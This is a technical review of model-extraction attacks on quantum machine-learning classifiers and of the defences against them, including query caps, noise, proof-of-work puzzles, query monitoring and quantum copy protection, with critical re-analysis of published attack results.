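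Their method also needs fewer inputs. It replaces the grid with the model's training data and fits a random sample of the frequencies. They tested it on forecasts of energy demand on an E.ON power plant, using data from 53 sensors, compressed to fewer features. For a nine-qubit, two-layer model, the surrogate had a mean squared error of 0.0224, or a typical error of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported share of frequencies used is 0.3 × 10⁻⁹%. This can't be a share of the 1.95 million frequencies that the usual formula gives for nine features, because it would amount to less than one frequency.

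In noiseless simulations with four to eight qubits, the number of data points needed to build the surrogate grew roughly linearly with the number of qubits. With simulated hardware noise, it grew much faster, perhaps exponentially. Noise that doesn't depend on the input changes only the Fourier coefficients, so in principle the model keeps its Fourier form, but a real machine also drifts, and its errors can vary with the gate angles. On an IBM processor, a four-qubit model had a mean squared error of 0.009, and a surrogate built from 1,131 data points had an error of 0.013.

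A thief without the owner's training data would need similar records from somewhere else. Hernicht and colleagues warn that if the data points don't represent the real distribution, the surrogate may have "little to no similarity" to the model. For a ten-qubit model, they reduced the surrogate's excess error from 25% to about 5% by adding 10,000 synthetic records. But they made those records with a generative model trained on the real data, which the thief would have to obtain first.

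### When surrogates fail

An owner can defeat the method most simply by choosing an encoding with many independent states. If the service maps each n-bit string to its own basis state, then m = 2ⁿ, and the secret can be a full lookup table like the one above. Loading many features several times has a similar effect, as in the example with 282 million grid inputs.

Keeping the encoding secret also makes a classifier harder to copy. *Supervised Learning with Quantum Hamiltonian Embeddings* (Molteni, Jeon and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a design in which the encoding is naturally secret. Training produces a quantum state, the lowest-energy state of an operator built from the whole training set. To classify a new record, the machine applies gates that depend on the record and measures the result. Each rotation angle is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights are also trained. These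 weights determine the frequencies, which the owner knows and a thief doesn't. Since the frequencies needn't be whole numbers, the thief can't assume they lie on the standard grid.

Molteni and colleagues show that the owner can still build a surrogate if the encoding circuit is shallow. A deeper encoding can invalidate their Fourier argument, but it does not always do so. For example, a deep block of Clifford gates between two shallow layers can leave a number of terms that grows only polynomially with the number of qubits. The owner can then measure the corresponding values once and make all later predictions classically.

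A large T doesn't always make copying hard either, because most coefficients may be close to zero. Wang, Du and Tao (2026), in *Learnable yet not simulable*, measure how widely the output is spread over its frequencies. They treat each term's average squared contribution as a probability and calculate the entropy S of the distribution, taking the largest value over all starting states. An output spread evenly over 2²⁰ terms has an entropy of 20 bits.

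For the hardest circuits with a given S, a classical learner needs at least on the order of

2^S/(Nv)

inputs, where N is the number of shots per input and v is the mean square of the output. With N = 1,024, v = ¼ and the constant set to 1, this is about 4,100 inputs at 20 bits and 4.3 billion at 40. Wang and colleagues also prove that polynomially many inputs are enough if S grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of qubits and the accuracy is fixed. That guarantee has little practical value at high accuracy, because its exponent is 12v/ε times as large. For a mean squared error of ε = 0.01, the factor is 300.

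Their results also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, there are low-entropy circuits whose outputs no efficient classical algorithm can predict from the circuit diagram alone. A classical learner can still predict these outputs efficiently after collecting data from the quantum machine. A thief collects this kind of data, so a circuit that can't be simulated efficiently on a classical computer isn't necessarily hard to copy.

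In simulations of circuits with 20 to 80 qubits and 6 to 21 input angles, between 200 and 700 examples were enough for the method to make nearly perfect predictions. However, the method first runs the secret circuit forwards and backwards in superposition to find out which frequencies matter, which no ordinary customer can do. On a six-qubit circuit with six input angles, it reached an R² of 0.96 with two frequencies and five examples. A rival method that lacks this access and picks frequencies by a fixed rule still had an R² of 0 with eight frequencies and 60 examples. A thief who receives only labels is closer to the position of the rival method.

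As with pseudorandom functions, a fast copy may exist that the thief can't find. Molteni and colleagues describe a task in which the label depends on the cube root of x modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes. Anyone with the secret key k can compute this root as xᵏ modulo N on an ordinary computer. Finding the key requires factoring N, and cryptographers believe that a classical learner can't learn the rule from labelled examples in a feasible time. A thief with a large quantum computer could factor N and recover the key.

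Other researchers have tested whether a classical model trained directly on the original data can do as well as a quantum one. Schreiber and colleagues found that Fourier series trained this way did better than the quantum models on all three problems they tried. Bowles, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Contextuality and inductive bias in quantum machine learning*, found a counterexample based on a game of rock, paper, scissors in which the players' expected payoffs always add up to zero. They built this rule into a quantum model, which then generalised better than its classical surrogates. Such an advantage in learning from scarce data doesn't prevent copying, because the trained model's outputs already reflect the rule and a thief can copy them without knowing the rule exists.

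### What the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem implies

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem shows that classical algorithms can imitate certain quantum algorithms on most inputs. A query in the theorem is one reading of the algorithm's own input, while a query in model extraction is one use of the finished model, so the theorem does not imply that every quantum classifier is easy to copy.

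Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits, and each read can be a superposition over many positions. After R reads, the probability of "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2R in the bits. The influence of a bit is the average, over all strings, of the squared change in this probability when the bit flips. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that PSI showed that if a polynomial of degree g has values between 0 and 1 and a constant variance, at least one bit has an influence of order 1/g⁶ or more.

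A classical algorithm can therefore read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat. When no influential bit is left, the polynomial is nearly constant, so its average is a good estimate of the quantum algorithm's probability of "yes". PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) shows that for any fixed error and any fixed fraction of exceptions, the estimate is within that error on all but that fraction of strings, and the number of classical reads grows at most polynomially in R.

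"Most strings" means most uniformly random strings, and customers' records are rarely random. The theorem also doesn't limit the imitator's computing time, since the imitator has to know the polynomial and work out which bits are influential. As Aaronson points out, the theorem has no effect on Shor's factoring algorithm, which relies on a highly structured input, or on simulations of physics and chemistry. It implies almost nothing about a classifier of short records, because a classical program can read the whole record.

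A classical program can need far fewer reads than a thief needs queries, or far more. If the secret is a lookup table on 20 bits, a classical program that knows the table needs only 20 reads, but a thief needs about a million queries to copy it completely. Now suppose a service either reports correctly whether a 1,000-bit string contains an odd number of 1s or always gives the opposite answer. A classical program has to read all 1,000 bits, but a thief who knows these are the only two possibilities needs just one query.

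## Extraction attacks tried on quantum classifiers

Researchers have attacked small quantum classifiers with roughly an ordinary customer's access, and have reported working copies from as few as 200 queries. These classifiers have four qubits, so d is only 16 and even a bound exponential in the number of qubits is small. The experiments therefore can't test how the number of queries grows with the number of qubits, but they show which methods work on noisy machines and how much the form of the classifier's answers matters.

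### QuantumLeak and its re-test

In *QuantumLeak*, Fu, Yang and Chu (2024) copied a classifier running on IBM_Auckland, a 27-qubit processor. The classifier sorted images into two classes, such as handwritten 0s and 1s or T-shirts and trousers, after ordinary software had reduced each image to eight numbers. Its circuit had two layers and 32 trained angles, like the 256-bit example used earlier.

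The attackers sent 6,000 images in each of three rounds, eight hours apart, because the machine's errors drift during the day. The 6,000 figure comes from the paper's cost comparison, but its description of the data gives a maximum of 3,000 images per dataset. Each answer was a vector of raw probabilities. The attackers trained separate substitute circuits on random subsets of the answers and combined the substitutes' predictions by vote. They trained with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few badly corrupted answers can't dominate.

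On all four tasks, the voting copy's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the original's on the same hardware. The copy was also 5 to 7 points more accurate than one made with CloudLeak, an attack designed for classical networks. The test set had only 500 images, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the three copies that slightly outscored the original may not be better.

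Substitute models usually became more accurate with more queries. A three-layer substitute's accuracy rose from 73.93% with 1,500 queries to 86.75% with 6,000. A one-layer substitute peaked at 74.62% with 3,000 queries and fell to 68.56% with 6,000. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which is odd because simpler models and larger datasets both tend to reduce overfitting. Chance differences between training runs could also have caused the drop.

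Fu and Chen (2024), in *Quantum Neural Network Extraction Attack via Split Co-Teaching*, retested QuantumLeak on another IBM machine, with 3,000 images and five rounds. In a preliminary experiment, QuantumLeak's lead over CloudLeak shrank to less than 2.5 points. Their main results imply a larger lead of at least 2.8 points on every task, since their own attack beat CloudLeak by 6.5 to 9.5 points and QuantumLeak by 0.1 to 3.7.

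Their attack uses the repeated rounds to find unreliable answers. If an image gets nearly the same probabilities each time, the attacker treats its answers as robust to noise, and otherwise as vulnerable. The attacker then trains two substitute models side by side, using the images in each batch that one model fits best to train the other, and discards a larger share of the vulnerable images than of the robust ones. On handwritten 0s and 1s, the copy reached 92.6%, while the original scored 98.8% in a noiseless simulation.

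### CopyQNN's 200 queries

The *CopyQNN* attack used 40 inputs in five rounds, or 200 queries, compared with 18,000 for QuantumLeak. Its targets were four-qubit classifiers on IBM_Brisbane. The copies averaged 79.0% accuracy over the paper's ten tasks, compared with 70.3% for QuantumLeak and 74.1% for a plain baseline. Accuracy varied widely between tasks, and on several two-class tasks it stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

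The attack includes a cleaning step that discards noisy answers before training. The paper calls it optimal to keep 60% of the data, but copies trained on all the data averaged 79.5%, slightly more than with cleaning. The cleaning step therefore can't explain the five-point lead over the baseline. A more likely cause is that the attackers had already trained the copy's encoder on data from another task, which gave it useful features before the first query.

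QuantumLeak was first reported to be clearly better than a simple attack, but later tests found it worse than one. The papers share authors, so these re-tests aren't independent, and there are few outside checks. Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list extraction among the threats to quantum models, but none of the five attacks they re-implemented is an extraction attack. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe query-based attacks on quantum models as less explored than other attacks, and note that researchers often simplify the queries and test only in simulation.

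### Labels, probabilities and noisy defences

Kundu, Kundu and Ghosh (2024), in *Evaluating Efficacy of Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses on Quantum Neural Networks*, measured how much worse an attacker does when the service returns only labels. They simulated four-qubit classifiers with added noise, each trained to sort images into four classes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The attacker had no images of the kind the classifier was trained to sort. To copy a digit classifier, for example, it sent 700 images of clothing, Japanese characters and letters.

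| Task | Original | Copy from labels | Copy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 89.6% | 72.6% | 88.0% |
| Clothing | 85.6% | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| Japanese characters | 79.6% | 68.0% | 77.6% |

On average, the copies trained on labels kept about 86% of the original's accuracy, and those trained on probabilities kept about 97%. With only 300 test images, the gaps of two or three points between the originals and the better copies could be chance, but the losses of 8 to 17 points in the copies trained on labels are probably real. An attacker who sees only labels might recover some of that loss by sending more queries, since each label carries less information than a set of probabilities.

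Sending random numbers instead of images worked much worse. This fits the earlier guarantees, which cover only inputs like the ones the attacker sampled. Query sets of different sizes led to similar final accuracy, but larger sets made training faster.

The simplest substitute circuit, which had no entangling gates, did better than the most complex one. Without entangling gates, each qubit depends only on the features loaded into it, so a few sines and cosines per qubit give the same answers. The attacker in this experiment therefore didn't need a quantum computer to run a good copy.

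Kundu and colleagues also tried two defences that use hardware noise. In one, the service switches at random between two devices; in the other, between two different circuits, each on its own device. Compared with an undefended service, the first changed 8% to 10% of the labels and the second 11% to 16%. Most copies lost little or no accuracy. The largest drop, about 13%, came from the two-circuit defence on the clothing task.

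Kundu and colleagues suggest that training on noisy machines makes the copies resistant to small disturbances. A simpler explanation follows from the formula for an effect. If a service chooses between effects E₁ and E₂ with equal probability, its average answer comes from ½(E₁ + E₂), which is also a valid effect. An attacker who fits many answers learns that average. The switching adds the same noise to individual answers for attackers and honest customers.

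### Accuracy and agreement

These experiments measure a copy by its task accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. Kundu and colleagues distinguish between matching a model's performance and matching its predictions, including its mistakes. Only the second is copying in the strict sense. In a two-class task, two equally accurate classifiers can disagree often if they make mistakes on different images, because they disagree whenever only one of them is right. Given QuantumLeak's published accuracies, the original and the copy must agree at least as often as shown below, assuming both were tested on the same images.

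| Two-class task | Original on hardware | QuantumLeak copy | Lowest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 86.18% | 86.75% | 73% |
| Digits 2 and 3 | 81.44% | 81.49% | 63% |
| T-shirts and trousers | 75.47% | 75.67% | 51% |
| Pullovers and dresses | 76.05% | 75.84% | 52% |

The true agreement between the copy and the original could also be above 99% in every row. Two classifiers choosing between two labels at random would agree half the time. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which tests extraction as part of a study of data privacy, uses agreement with the target's outputs as its central measure and reports it for a fixed budget of 500 queries. A quantum version of this test should also run the original twice on the same inputs, because a noisy service can return different labels for the same input.

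Accuracy on public images has another weakness as evidence of theft, because the digit and clothing collections come with correct labels. A thief who wants a classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s can train on those labels, which contain none of the service's errors, without sending any queries. The attack by Kundu and colleagues is more convincing in this respect, because its images came from other collections and the attacker had no correct labels for the task.

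The attackers also knew more than their threat models allow. QuantumLeak supposedly treats the circuit design as unknown, but Fu and colleagues included the original's design among the attacker's candidates. They argue that researchers use so few designs that a real attacker might well include the right one. That is plausible, but the headline accuracies all come from substitutes with the matching design, and one of the two other designs they tried did noticeably worse. The best results of Fu and Chen and the reported results of *CopyQNN* also come from substitutes that share the original's design.

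Finally, a laptop can simulate any of these circuits, and a thief may not even need to. Suppose the QuantumLeak classifier loads its eight numbers as the amplitudes of a quantum state, as Fu and colleagues describe. After rescaling, every entry of ρ(x) is then the product of two of those numbers, and there are only 36 different products. The probability of "yes" is a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, with 1 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ 8.

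The thief can find the 36 weights by ordinary linear regression, without an ensemble or any knowledge of the gates. Errors in loading the data would make the fit imperfect, but 6,000 images are plenty for 36 unknowns. Much of the effort in these papers goes into training quantum circuits on noisy answers, which a thief could avoid.

### Why 200 queries contradict no lower bound

In theory, a four-qubit classifier can be copied with few queries. According to the earlier calculations, 162 requests of 1,024 shots each are enough to copy a classifier with four angle-encoded features to within 0.1 on every input. Reconstructing an arbitrary four-qubit effect to the same accuracy would take about 15,700 such requests, if the attacker could prepare the necessary states. QuantumLeak used 18,000 requests, more than either figure.

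The success of *CopyQNN* with 200 queries is less surprising given how much information the answers can carry. Two hundred single-shot labels could carry at most 200 bits, but the service returned probabilities, which can carry more. If each answer averages 1,024 shots and the queries are divided among 40 inputs, each input gets five answers, or 5,120 shots in total. That many shots can distinguish about 72 levels of probability, which is roughly six bits per input. The 40 inputs then supply about 250 bits, close to the 256 needed to specify 32 angles to 8 bits each.

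The attackers also started with a pre-trained encoder and the right circuit design, so they needed fewer bits from their queries.

The standard of success was also low. A copy with 79% accuracy mislabels about one image in five, so it could fail any reasonable test of worst-case error. The bounds for average error apply to such copies, but they allow small query counts when the permitted error is large. The QuantumLeak circuit has eight two-qubit gates, so with a root-mean-square error of 0.3, the G/ε² rule gives about 90 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

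To test the bounds, researchers would have to copy classifiers with more and more qubits, hold the required agreement between copy and original fixed, and record the smallest number of queries that reaches it. They would also have to vary the circuits' gate counts separately, since theory predicts that the number of queries grows very differently for small circuits than for arbitrary ones.

Query counts also leave out side channels, such as power readings from a machine's control electronics. Brügmann, Herr and colleagues showed in *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) that someone with privileged access can use side channels to learn a circuit's structure without any queries.

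### Hardware tokens learned from queries

Security researchers have a longer history of attacking devices that are supposed to be impossible to copy. A physical unclonable function is a device whose tiny manufacturing flaws give it a unique pattern of responses. In 2021 Phalak and colleagues proposed using a quantum computer's flaws in this way, so that cloud customers could check they were getting the machine they had paid for.

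The customer sends one angle for each qubit. The machine rotates each qubit by its angle, applies a Hadamard gate, measures, and returns each qubit's average result over many shots. On a perfect machine, this average would follow a sine curve as the angle changes. Flaws distort the curve differently for each qubit. The customer accepts the responses if they are close enough to ones recorded earlier, when the machine's identity was certain.

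In *Learning Classical Readout Quantum PUFs based on single-qubit gates*, Pirnay, Pappa and Seifert (2021) showed that a dishonest cloud provider could defeat the identity check. The provider first builds a model of the good machine's responses, then sends customers' jobs to a cheaper machine and uses the model to answer the checks. To build the model, the researchers ran the 27-qubit ibmq_mumbai at 30 equally spaced angles, with 2,000 shots at each, and fitted a degree-10 polynomial to each qubit's responses. The check would have accepted almost all of the model's predicted responses to 15 new random challenges.

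The token was easy to learn because its qubits are never entangled. Each qubit's response depends only on its own angle, so the attacker has to learn 27 separate curves, and every run gives a point on each of them. If customers could choose only from the 30 angles in the experiment, there would still be 30²⁷ possible challenges, or about 8 × 10³⁹. Thirty requests were enough to predict nearly all the responses, so a huge number of possible challenges doesn't guarantee that a device is hard to copy.

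Pirnay and colleagues also attacked versions in which each qubit goes through a chain of rotations about two axes. They measured a 30 × 30 grid of angle pairs, then predicted the response to a longer chain by adding its angles for each axis. The check again accepted almost all the forgeries. Adding the angles ignores the order of the rotations, which generally matters, so the attack's success suggests that the check may also have been too lenient.

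They concluded that a secure token of this kind needs entanglement. They also asked whether restricting the attacker to averages could help the designer, since the token's responses are answers to statistical queries, and some quantum states and circuits are provably hard to learn from such queries. However, an attacker with direct access to the machine can also use the individual outcomes.

Wadhwa and Doosti studied a broader class of tokens, including ones with entanglement. Under practical assumptions about the device, their algorithm for predicting a process's outputs from averages lets an attacker answer the identity check. The attack takes quasi-polynomial time, so it doesn't formally break the tokens, but any polynomial-time algorithm for the same prediction task would.

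Their exponential lower bounds for copying a whole process don't rule out such an algorithm, because a forger only has to predict the responses to typical challenges. To prove a token secure, its designer would have to show that predicting those responses is also hard.

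## What the bounds offer a cloud provider

A provider can limit how many queries each customer sends, but a lower bound justifies a particular limit only if it comes with exact numbers. Many of the theorems above show that making a copy takes "on the order of d²" uses but leave the constant open. If the constant were 0.001, the bound for an unrestricted twenty-qubit effect would still be about a billion uses, but the bound for four qubits would be less than one use. The provider also has to check that its model belongs to the class in the theorem, that customers have the access the theorem assumes, and that the theorem's measure of error matters commercially.

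### Two query caps

The lookup tables described earlier are simple enough to give exact numbers. Suppose the service always returns the label stored for each n-bit record, and the thief considers all tables of k = 2ⁿ labels equally likely. After N queries on different records, the thief knows N labels and has to guess the rest, with an even chance of being right each time. On average, the copy therefore matches the original on a share

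½(1 + N/k)

of all records, and nobody limited to N ordinary queries can do better. Matching 90% of the records takes 0.8k queries.

For 20-bit records, the bound is 838,861 queries. If customers typically check 5,000 records a month, a monthly cap of 10,000 queries allows twice their usual use, and a thief with one account would need seven years to make enough queries. After the first year, the copy would match the original on about 56% of records, little better than guessing.

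For 10-bit records, the thief needs only 820 queries. The same customers would send that many in five days, so a query cap low enough to stop the thief would also stop those customers.

The useful cap protects a classifier that nobody can run yet. The circuit for such a table takes about one two-qubit gate per entry, so the 20-bit version needs about a million gates. With one error per ten thousand gates, each run would contain about a hundred errors. The 10-bit version needs about a thousand gates, which is much more realistic. By the earlier covering-net argument, about 80 million labels are enough to copy any 50-qubit circuit with 1,000 gates to within an error of 0.1, so no average-case cap above that number can be justified for such a circuit. A company with ten million transactions a month would reach it in eight months.

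### Shared accounts, prior data and easy models

The 20-bit cap works only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person. A thief with 84 accounts could send 838,861 queries in a month without exceeding the cap on any account. The provider can't solve this by capping total queries across all accounts, because 210 honest customers with 5,000 records each already send more than a million queries a month.

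The 90% figure also refers to all possible records, but customers' records may be far less varied. If 5,000 common records make up 95% of the traffic, a thief can use half of one month's allowance to query just those and have a copy that matches the service on more than 97% of the traffic.

Thieves rarely start from nothing, either. Suppose a model trained on public data already gets 85% of the table right, with its mistakes scattered unpredictably. The thief has to query only a third of the table to reach 90%. If the public model already gets 90% right, the thief needs no queries. Attacks on classical image classifiers suggest how much prior knowledge matters. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared known attacks on three standard image collections. An attacker with images from the right domain needed fewer than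 10,000 queries and only the labels. An attacker with only synthetic images needed 2 million queries on two of the collections and 20 million on the third.

The deployed model may also be much easier to copy than the class it belongs to. A model whose label depends on only 5 of the 20 bits is still one of the tables that the bound covers, but there are only about 7 × 10¹³ tables of this kind. A thief who guesses that the model is one of them needs about 360 random labels to make a copy that is right on 90% of records, with 99% confidence. An owner who trained a good classifier on 20,000 labelled records can't have an arbitrary table, because that many labels of an arbitrary table give a copy that is right only 51% of the time. Some method evidently generalises from 20,000 records, and a thief may find it too.

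### Returning less information

The simplest defence is to return a label instead of a probability. An average over 1,024 shots carries about five bits and a label at most one, so this can multiply the minimum number of queries by about five. For the circuit with 32 angles, it raises the minimum from around 50 to 256. But honest customers can no longer rank their records. A bank with enough staff to check a hundred payments a day needs to know which hundred are the most suspicious, and it can't tell that from a list of 3,000 payments all labelled "fraud".

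Reducing the number of shots per request from 1,024 to 16 raises the standard error from at most 1.6 percentage points to at most 12.5. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.6, the majority label is then wrong about 21% of the time, whereas with 1,024 shots it is practically never wrong. The thief is less affected, because fitting a model to many different inputs averages out the noise. By the 1/ε² rule, the thief needs about the same total number of shots, spread over 64 times as many requests. This helps a provider that limits requests, but not one that charges by machine time, since the thief's bill stays the same.

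Providers can also add noise on purpose by flipping each label with probability η. When the probabilities are near ½, this multiplies the number of labels a thief needs by 1/(1 − 2η)², the same factor as for the noisy examples discussed earlier. If the provider flips 10% of labels, the thief needs 56% more queries, and if it flips 25%, the thief needs four times as many. That is little protection given that honest customers would get wrong answers at the same rates.

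Concentrating the noise where the thief needs information most can still leave honest customers with the same average error rate as the thief. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, analysed a service that returns coin flips in one region of the data and honest labels elsewhere. Suppose the region contains a share 2ε of all queries. Honest customers get a wrong label on half of these, so their error rate is ε. The coin flips give the thief no information about the region. If a rival model exists that disagrees with the original throughout the region and agrees everywhere else, the thief has no way to choose between the two, and picking one at random also gives an average error of ε.

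That result depends on the rival model existing, and this condition is hard to meet. A classifier with four angle-encoded features has only 81 coefficients, so changing its answers in one region usually changes them elsewhere. A thief could then rule out the rival using the honest labels alone, and only the honest customers would lose accuracy.

Other patterns of noise can favour either the provider or the thief. In one simulation by Xian and colleagues, the distorted service gave honest customers the right label 86% of the time, while the thief's copy was right 92% of the time. With a milder distortion and worse-placed queries, the service was right 98% of the time and the copy 90%. The thief chooses the queries, so a provider can't count on the second result.

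In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the noise depend on each customer's history. Their defence for classical networks measures how close a query is to the centre of its class, because they found that copies trained on central examples performed better. Once a customer's queries have covered too much of a class, the service returns probabilities designed to make a copy worse during training. The researchers report that this reduces the original model's accuracy relatively little. But the method assumes that customers receive full probabilities and that the thief trains with one of two common loss functions. Typical records also lie near the centre, so a large honest customer could trigger the defence with ordinary data.

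### Making queries expensive

A provider could accept that copying is possible and try to make it cost more than the model is worth. At the low end of Kundu and Ghosh's figures, training takes about 100 million shots. At 100 microseconds per shot and $1.60 per second, that costs $16,000.

At the same rates, a request with 1,024 shots costs about 16 cents. The 18,000 requests of the QuantumLeak attack would cost about $2,900, and the 200 requests of *CopyQNN* about $33. The provider would have to charge $80 per request to make those 200 requests as expensive as training, and honest customers would pay the same price. If the price per request rose with the number of requests, it would rise most for the largest honest customers.

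Dziedzic and colleagues propose instead to make customers do computing work based on how much information their queries reveal. Before seeing an answer, the customer has to find a suffix that gives a text a hash (a short digital fingerprint) beginning with a certain number of zero bits. With b zeros this takes 2ᵇ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The provider can check the suffix by computing a single hash.

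The provider sets each puzzle's difficulty by how much the customer has learned so far. To estimate this, it trains a group of models on separate parts of its data and has them vote on each query. If they disagree, the answer reveals more about the training data, and the next puzzle is harder. In tests on four datasets and eight attacks, this estimate grew up to seven times faster for thieves than for honest users. The computation required rose by up to 100 times for thieves and by less than two times for honest users.

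This is a much better ratio than noise can offer, but it relies on the thief's queries looking unusual. A thief who sends the same kind of records as honest customers should face similar puzzles. Puzzles also might not matter much because classical computing is so much cheaper than quantum computing. At the price Kundu and Ghosh give for a graphics processor, a one-minute puzzle costs about 4 cents, which raises the cost of a 1,024-shot request by only 25%. The delay would be a much bigger problem for an honest customer who needs an answer immediately than the added cost would be for a thief.

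### Detecting suspicious queries

Providers can also analyse queries and block customers who seem to be extracting the model. PRADA, a detector for classical services, is based on the assumption that the distances between an honest customer's queries follow a normal distribution, and it flags departures as possible attacks. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that PRADA fails against thieves who send only natural data.

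Better statistics can't always solve this problem. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) study someone who learns a function by choosing queries while an eavesdropper sees every query and answer. They prove that for some functions the learner can succeed while the eavesdropper learns nothing beyond what random examples would reveal. More exactly, a simulator that sees only random examples and doesn't know what the learner is looking for can produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one.

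The proof assumes that it is hard to learn parity with noise (LPN), which means finding a secret parity rule from random examples when some of the labels are wrong. The problem becomes easy if the learner can choose its queries, because it can ask about one bit at a time and repeat each question until the noise averages out. Such queries would be obvious to anyone watching, but Canetti and Karchmer showed that an equally effective set of queries can look random.

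A provider that monitors its service is in the eavesdropper's position. If it could efficiently distinguish this kind of thief from a customer who sends random inputs, it could also break the LPN assumption. The result matters only for models that are hard to learn from random examples, because a thief can copy other models by sending random inputs and doesn't need to disguise its queries.

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer turned this into a theorem about monitors. A monitor is complete if honest customers can use the service freely, and sound if it stops thieves from reverse-engineering the model. Karchmer proved that for models computable by polynomial-size decision trees, no efficient monitor that meets a basic version of completeness can be sound, unless LPN can be solved in subexponential time.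 Quantum circuits can compute these trees, so under the same conditions no efficient monitor can protect every quantum classifier of moderate size.

The theorem leaves providers some room:

- It covers only monitors that analyse queries, so a provider can still check customers' identities and payment details.
- It shows that monitoring fails for some models in the class, which may not include the provider's own.
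- The covert queries for decision trees imitate uniformly random inputs, and real payment records aren't random. Karchmer extended the method to some distributions in which the features are independent but not uniform, though only for functions that depend on very few of them.

Karchmer also shows that if a monitor is both complete and sound, and a typical model in the class is hard to learn from random examples, the service is provably secure against extraction. The monitor forces the thief to query the model like an ordinary customer, and such queries aren't enough to learn it in a feasible time. Monitoring can't replace hardness of learning, so the provider has to establish that separately.

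Research on covert quantum learning has not yet shown whether thieves could hide quantum queries in the same way. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) avoids assumptions like LPN, but its settings differ from a cloud classifier. In one, the learner hides which property of a quantum state it is interested in. Classical shadows do this automatically, since the learner measures first and chooses the property later. An observer can still see that the learner is collecting data, which is what a thief would need to hide. In the other settings, the learner hides the object it is learning, using a private source of data about that object. A thief has no such source, and the provider already knows its own model. Anand and colleagues write that the implications for "(possibly quantum) model stealing" remain to be explored.

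### Quantum copy protection

Instead of answering queries, a company could sell its classifier as a quantum state that customers can run but not duplicate. The no-cloning theorem alone doesn't make this secure, because a pirate needs only a second program that gives the same answers, not a perfect copy of the state.

Aaronson (2011), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, proved that no one can copy-protect a function that is efficiently learnable from its answers. A pirate can buy the program, run it on the inputs the learning algorithm requires, and obtain a description that can be copied any number of times. Measurement usually damages a quantum state, but if one outcome has probability 1 − ε, the pirate can restore the state to within √ε of the original. If the program errs once in a million runs, the pirate can restore its state to within 0.001 after each run, and combining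 several copies reduces the error much further. A seller can't prevent this without also preventing honest customers from using the program repeatedly.

The same argument applies to approximate copies. If a learning algorithm gets 90% of the answers right, no protection can reliably stop a pirate from producing more programs that are right 90% of the time. So a classifier that a thief could copy efficiently through a cloud interface can't be copy-protected either.

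Hardness of learning has to mean computational hardness here, because Aaronson also proved that a pirate with unlimited computing power can break any scheme. The states for two different functions must differ, since they give different answers on some input. These differences build up over many copies until a single joint measurement can identify the function. If the function has an m-bit description, a number of copies proportional to m is enough. There may be no efficient way to perform this measurement, and copy protection depends on there being none.

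For functions that are hard to learn, the theory is more encouraging. Aaronson showed that copy protection is possible if everyone can use a certain quantum oracle, a black box that applies a fixed quantum operation. Aaronson, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection*, replaced this with ordinary classical black boxes. Their scheme uses a signing token, a quantum state that can produce a valid signature for the bit 0 or for the bit 1, but never for both. To protect a function f, the seller picks a random function H and gives the customer one token and two black boxes:

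- Given x and a signature of 0, one box returns H(x).
- Given x and a signature of 1, the other returns f(x) ⊕ H(x).

Adding the two results modulo 2 gives f(x). The token can't provide both signatures, but the customer can get both results without measuring a signature. The token can generate a superposition of all valid signatures of 0, and the box gives the same H(x) for each of them. Reading H(x) therefore barely disturbs the token, and the customer can restore it, use it for the other box, and later reuse it for new inputs.

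Suppose a pirate turns the package into two working programs. If one of them never used the second box, it would be computing f with only random numbers for help, so the pirate could have learned f from its answers alone, which contradicts the assumption that f is hard to learn. The same argument rules out a program that never uses the first box. One program must therefore present a signature of 1 and the other a signature of 0, and someone who intercepted both would have the two signatures that the token can't produce. Most of the full proof is spent showing that this still holds when the two programs are entangled.

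Real software is never a perfect black box. A seller would have to use obfuscation, which scrambles code so that people can run it without understanding it, and the proof doesn't cover this step. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) describes Ananth and La Placa's result that no copy-protection scheme works for every function if learning with errors is hard for quantum computers and a quantum form of fully homomorphic encryption (which allows computation on encrypted data) is possible. Their counterexamples are contrived functions that are hard to learn from answers but easy to recover from any working code. Aaronson and colleagues conjecture that their scheme is secure for functions that can carry a watermark, a mark that nobody can remove without breaking the program.

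Recent work still requires the protected function to be unlearnable. *More is Less* (2026) builds a scheme from another kind of quantum oracle and calls unlearnability a key property of the functions it protects. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) gives a scheme for pseudorandom functions, which are designed to be unlearnable, unlike trained classifiers.

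### The operator's view

To run a classifier on a rented quantum computer, its owner has to send the provider the circuit. Kundu and Ghosh describe how a compiler translates the circuit into the machine's own gates, assigns its qubits to physical ones and places it in a queue. The trained angles and the customer's input are both written into the gates. For the classifier with 32 angles of 8 bits each, the secret is 32 bytes long, and an operator who saves the job file has a perfect copy without making any queries.

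Even without the file, an insider could work out the gates from the power readings mentioned earlier. Kundu and Ghosh warn that other users could also learn something if the machine doesn't reset its qubits properly between jobs, because traces of one customer's state can carry over into the next run.

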